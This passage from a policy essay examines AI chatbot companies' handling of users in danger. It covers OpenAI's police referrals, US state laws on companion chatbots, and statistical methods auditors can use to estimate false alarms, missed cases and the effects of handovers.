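Referrals also bypass some of the checks on ordinary police requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. The company says it evaluates each one for privacy, safety and compliance with the law. In a referral, OpenAI contacts the police without being asked. It made more referrals in three months than it received content requests in six. The user has no chance to object before the police learn of the conversation. The information can also go to police in another country, as it did in Brazil, whose methods the company knows little about.

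Fear of the police could lead some users to hide violent thoughts, just as it could lead some to hide suicidal ones. Justice William Clark made a similar argument in his dissent in the Tarasoff case. He said a duty to warn would discourage patients from seeking treatment or speaking openly, and would lead therapists to confine people who were not dangerous.

These objections apply most strongly to sending officers to someone's home on weak evidence, and less to getting a second opinion. Giansante reports that Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed a procedure in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police needed to know. The threshold for referring a conversation to such a panel could be lower than for referring it to the police, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than an unnecessary police visit. But more strangers would read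 private conversations, and the panel would need its own rule for when to call the police.

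## Checking a handover policy: what the law requires and what an audit must measure

OpenAI published its count of police referrals without the figures that would show whether the referrals were justified. Several US states now require companies to publish how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, and some also require a yearly count of referrals to helplines. But California, New York, Oregon and Washington don't require companies to publish how many people in danger their systems miss or how many of their flags are false. Auditors can estimate both if they are allowed to read some of the conversations the system didn't flag.

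### What state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A company may not offer a companion chatbot in California without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

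From 1 July 2027, companies must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and a description of their protocols. The office will post the data online. The report may not contain anything else, so a company that wanted to disclose its error rates would have to publish them elsewhere.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also have required regular independent audits of each company. Trade groups, including TechNet, opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The final law requires neither the counts nor the audits.

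New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It applies to systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, according to the full text in the AI policy archive AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but companies don't have to report anything.

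General assistants such as ChatGPT may fall under some of these laws but not others. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it may include assistants whose main purpose is not companionship. Oregon's and New York's definitions require specific behaviour, such as asking unprompted emotional questions.

| Law | In force | Response to a user in danger | What the company must publish |
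|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Refer to a crisis service | Nothing |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Refer to a crisis service | Protocol; the state posts a yearly count of referrals |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Refer, then do more if the user continues | Protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Refer, including for eating disorders | Protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
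| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | For children, alert a parent or offer direct access to a helpline | Child safety policy and, from 2029, a summary of an audit |

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what more a chatbot does for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the helpline number. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this "additional intervention", so it is not yet clear whether it must involve a human.

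MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require referrals to crisis services. Most of these requirements concern only danger to the user. Connecticut's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it, also requires companies to detect signs of imminent physical violence.

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law, comes closest to setting a threshold for a handover. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law applies when a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a quick way to connect to a helpline. The law lets the company decide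 how likely the harm must be, so one that requires very strong evidence will rarely have to act.

Adam's Law also requires an independent audit of child safety by 2029 and another every two years, although companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports on the company's policies, whether it followed them and how it tested its protections. But the law doesn't list any error rates that the auditor must report, so a company with a poor detector could apparently still comply. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report, which then stays confidential. The public gets only a "high-level" summary. Earlier versions of the bill, listed by CalMatters (2026), would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits.

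### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has published a protocol of the kind California requires. It describes the automatic detection and helpline banner discussed earlier. According to the protocol, the detection also covers users who ask how to help someone else. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from another user, and under these it considers how specific and imminent the risk is. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but the protocol includes no results.

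OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months, according to Rijo. OpenAI has promised to explain how it detects, investigates and responds to violence and other safety problems, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figure. It already publishes half-yearly counts of its reports on child exploitation (126,597 in the first half of 2026), so it could also publish counts of self-harm alerts and police referrals. But even full counts would not show how accurate its decisions are.

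### Why a count of referrals is not enough

Suppose two companies each have 65,000 users in danger during a year, and each refers 100,000 users to a helpline once. The numbers are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users in danger who got one | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Missed cases | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 60% | 5% |
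| Sensitivity | 92% | 8% |

Under SB 243, both companies would report 100,000. The law also requires a count of notices, not people, so a company that shows a banner after every worrying message will report many more than one that shows it once a day. If the count doubles from one year to the next, more users may be in distress, or the company may have gained users, lowered its threshold or started repeating the banner more often.

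### Reading the flagged chats

An audit needs a definition of danger that people can apply to a transcript, such as "a clinician would want a human to contact this user today". For example, a system might flag 10,000 of the one million conversations it has in a week. If auditors choose 400 of the flagged chats at random and clinicians judge 60 of them dangerous, the PPV (the share of flagged chats that are dangerous) is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 19%. About 1,500 of the 10,000 flagged chats are therefore dangerous.

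This part of the audit takes fairly little work, because dangerous chats are common among the flagged ones. But the flagged chats contain no information about the people the system missed.

### Searching for the missed cases

To find missed cases, auditors have to read chats that the system did not flag. Suppose they read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged chats, chosen at random, and find no danger in any of them. If a share q of all unflagged chats is dangerous, the chance of this result is

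(1 − q)^3,000

This chance is 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the auditors can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, if they find no cases among n chats, the upper limit is about 3/n. A rate of 0.1% would mean 990 missed cases among the unflagged chats in this example. Since the system found about 1,500 dangerous chats, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require reading 30,000 chats and finding no danger in any of them. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours.

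Auditors can make better use of their time if the system gives every chat a score, because most missed cases probably have scores just below the threshold. They can divide the unflagged chats into bands by score and read a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Each dangerous chat they find then stands for all the similar chats they did not read. In a band with N chats, of which the auditors read n and find d dangerous, the estimated number of missed cases is

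(N / n) × d

Adding up the bands gives the total.

| Score | Unflagged chats (N) | Read (n) | Dangerous (d) | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 80 × 2 = 160 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 600 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 990,000 | 3,000 | 12 | 360 |

The system flagged 1,500 dangerous chats and missed an estimated 360, so its sensitivity was about 81%. Without the weights, the auditors would have divided 12 by 3,000 and concluded that 0.4% of unflagged chats were dangerous, which would mean almost 4,000 missed cases.

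Suppose 380 cases were missed, with 200 in the top band, 160 in the middle and 20 in the lowest. A simple random sample of 3,000 chats would contain about one of them, and its estimate would typically be off by about 350, compared with about 170 for the estimate from the bands. A simple random sample would need about 13,000 chats to be as precise as the banded one.

The gain from sampling by score band depends on the scores being informative. Finding no danger in 1,500 chats from the lowest band is still consistent with a rate of 0.2%, or 1,800 missed cases. If the system gives very low scores to a whole group of people in danger, such as those who write in slang it doesn't recognise, the auditors could easily overlook them. A simple random sample is better for setting an upper limit on missed cases that doesn't rely on the scores. Auditors could split their reading time between the two methods,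 or search the lowest band with a detector that makes different mistakes.

Readers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If a reader wrongly marks one harmless chat in the lowest band as dangerous, the estimate rises by 600, so a panel should check every marked chat. If tests show that readers notice only 80% of dangerous chats, the estimate of 360 should rise to 360 / 0.8, or 450.

### When the records mislead

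Companies usually find out whether a chat was dangerous only if they flagged it, which leads to *verification bias*. Suppose the company in the example reads all 10,000 flagged chats, finds that 1,500 were dangerous, and hears of five missed cases from families and the news. Its apparent sensitivity would be 1,500 out of 1,505, or 99.7%, compared with the audit's estimate of 81%.

Adam's Law could make this bias worse. It requires companies to keep chats for at least three years if they indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, but only after the company has given a crisis notice or learned that a child died or was seriously harmed. A company may delete the chats of a child it never flagged and never heard about. But the law also requires a way for outsiders to report incidents, which should reveal some missed cases.

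Verification bias can also make a better detector look worse. If a new version flags chats that the old one ignored, those chats have no labels, so a company that treats unlabelled chats as harmless will count them all as false alarms.

Successful handovers also distort the records because, as with effective hospital treatment, a suicide attempt they prevent looks like a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged users would attempt suicide without help, and handovers prevent 40 of those attempts. An auditor who counts attempts will see 60 and put the PPV at 6% instead of 10%. If the company improves its help and prevents 80 attempts, the apparent PPV falls to 2%. A harmful handover can raise the apparent PPV, because if a needless detention drives someone to attempt suicide, the auditor will count that flag as correct.

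Some responses also cut off evidence of what the user intended. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence. Nobody will then see whether the user's next message would have been a plan or part of a novel.

Auditors can avoid these problems by judging each conversation as it stood when the system made its decision. They should cut each transcript at that point, hide the score, mix flagged and unflagged chats, and have two clinicians rate each one separately. A third can settle disagreements. The audit should report how often the first two agreed, since a PPV of 15% means little if a different pair of clinicians would have produced 8% or 25%.

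A clinician who finds someone in danger during this kind of blind rating can't ethically record a number and move on. The audit therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for passing such cases to the company's crisis team once the rating is recorded. It should also use recent chats, because help may come too late for someone who wrote two months ago.

### Testing the reviewers and the whole chain

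A company can estimate how many dangerous chats its reviewers miss by adding known test cases to their normal queue. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If reviewers forward 45 of 50 test cases, they catch about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not which chats are tests. The company must stop a test case before it leads to an alert, and it should pause the tests when the queue is long, because each test delays help for a real user. It should use invented chats, or real ones only with the user's permission.

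Auditors can use scripted test users to check every step from the first message to the alert, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did in its tests of parental alerts. They should control both the user's account and the contact's, so that no real parent gets a frightening message. In some scripts, the user should only hint at danger. Others should be harmless, such as a novelist working on a suicide scene, to measure false alarms. As with a case-control study, the results can't provide a PPV for ordinary use.

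Testing police referrals this way is riskier, since a convincing script could send officers to someone's door. Someone at the company has to know which accounts are tests and stop the referral at the last step. That person should not work with the reviewers, who might treat the test accounts more carefully if they learned which ones they were.

### Finding out whether handovers help

An audit should also look at what happens to users after a handover. One method, *regression discontinuity*, compares users just above the threshold with users just below it. Suppose a company alerts a user's contacts when the user's risk score is 0.80 or more. Of the 20,000 users just below that score, 1.0% later need hospital treatment for self-harm, compared with 0.8% of the 20,000 just above it. The two groups were in almost equal danger beforehand, so the alerts probably caused the difference of 0.2 percentage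 points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.4.

Nobody loses help because of this comparison, since the company applies its usual threshold. But the result applies only to users near the threshold, and it would be misleading if a different response, such as a banner, started at the same score. The company would also have to track the health of thousands of people who were never flagged and may not know they are being tracked.

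Random assignment gives stronger evidence. A company could choose a narrow range of scores in which clinicians disagree about whether to alert a contact, then randomly assign users in that range to have a contact alerted or not. It would need about 35,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital-treated self-harm from 1.0% to 0.8%. That is huge for a medical trial, but a company with a billion users could run it.

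Assigning alerts at random would be wrong for anyone in obvious danger, but it is justifiable for borderline users because the company doesn't know whether an alert helps them. In Simon's trial, the offer of skills training seemed harmless but increased self-harm, and nobody would have found out without random assignment. Both groups should still see a helpline number, users should agree to take part when they sign up for alerts, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial if either group does worse. A company with too few reviewers could also use a lottery to choose which chats to review among those with similar scores. Some of those chats would go unread anyway, so the lottery wouldn't reduce the number reviewed.

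### Checking each language and age group

A good average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose auditors test the system on 900 dangerous chats in English and 100 in Polish, and it flags 810 and 40 of them. Its overall sensitivity is 85%, but 90% in English and 40% in Polish. A random sample of the company's chats might include only ten dangerous ones in Polish. If the system flagged seven of those, its true sensitivity in Polish could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Auditors therefore need to collect extra cases from smaller groups and have them read by people fluent in each language, because translation can remove hints that a chat is dangerous.

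The PPV is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on the base rate. Two age groups could have very different PPVs even if the system recognises danger equally well in both.

Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to. Some teenagers register as adults, and chatbot companies rarely ask about ethnicity. Collecting that information for an audit would create a new store of sensitive data. Auditors could avoid that risk by testing the system with scripted messages in different dialects, though this would give a rougher comparison between groups.

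### Repeating the audit after each update

An audit can be out of date within weeks, because companies often replace their models. Under Adam's Law, a company needs a new audit before a major change only if its own risk assessment finds an increased risk to children. Otherwise, two years can pass between audits.

Updates to the chatbot can affect detection even if the detector stays the same. The detector has less evidence if the chatbot asks fewer questions, as ChatGPT did after the teen version launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October 2026 update, lists mental health tests with simulated users. Auditors should ask for similar tests of the whole product, including its flags and alerts.

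To compare two versions of a detector, a company can run both on the same chats and have auditors read a sample of the chats that only one version flags. Suppose each version flags 10,000 chats a week, including 8,000 that both flag. The auditors read 200 of the 2,000 chats that only the old version flags and find 30 dangerous ones, which implies about 300 among the 2,000. They also read 200 of the 2,000 that only the new version flags and find 50, which implies about 500. The new version therefore finds about 200 more dangerous chats a week with the same number of flags. The auditors don't need to know how many dangerous chats both versions miss, because that number doesn't affect the difference.

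### Health records and the privacy cost

Auditors would have to match accounts with death and hospital records to find out how many users died by suicide without writing anything alarming, because chats alone can't show this. At the US rate of about 15 suicide deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 150 of every million users who agreed to the matching would die by suicide in a year. If the system had flagged 30 of those people in the month before they died, it would have caught 20%. Some of the other 120 may never have mentioned their distress to the chatbot, so clinicians would have to read their last chats to judge which deaths the system could have predicted.

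A health agency could do the matching and return only totals, so that the company never learned who had been in hospital. But users would have to give their real names and agree in advance. People who are hiding a plan may be less willing to do so, in which case the results would not apply to them.

The audit also intrudes on users. In the example, clinicians read 3,400 chats, and 3,328 of them involve no danger. With two raters, two strangers read each of those private conversations. OpenAI tells users of Trusted Contact that reviewers receive a conversation under the scheme only after the user has seen a warning, so reading unflagged chats would require separate permission. Auditors can reduce the harm by removing names, working in a secure room and taking no copies. Adam's Law allows companies to impose rules like these on their auditors.

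The audit intrudes on privacy much less than the policy it checks. The system in the example flags about 8,500 harmless chats every week. If reviewers read them all, normal operation exposes about as many harmless chats in three days as the whole audit does. A company that lets its staff read flagged chats every day can't easily cite privacy to refuse a yearly audit.

### What an auditor should ask for

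- The definition of danger and the threshold for each response, with the date of the last change
- The number of users and chats that the system screened and flagged, and how many of those led to a human review, an alert or a police referral
- The PPV at each of these steps, with its confidence interval
- The estimated number of missed cases, how many unflagged chats the auditors read and how they chose them
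- The share of known test cases that reviewers forwarded, and how often independent clinicians agreed
- The time from the first worrying message to the human response
- What happened after each type of handover, including needless police visits and detentions
- The error rates for each language and age group, before and after every major update
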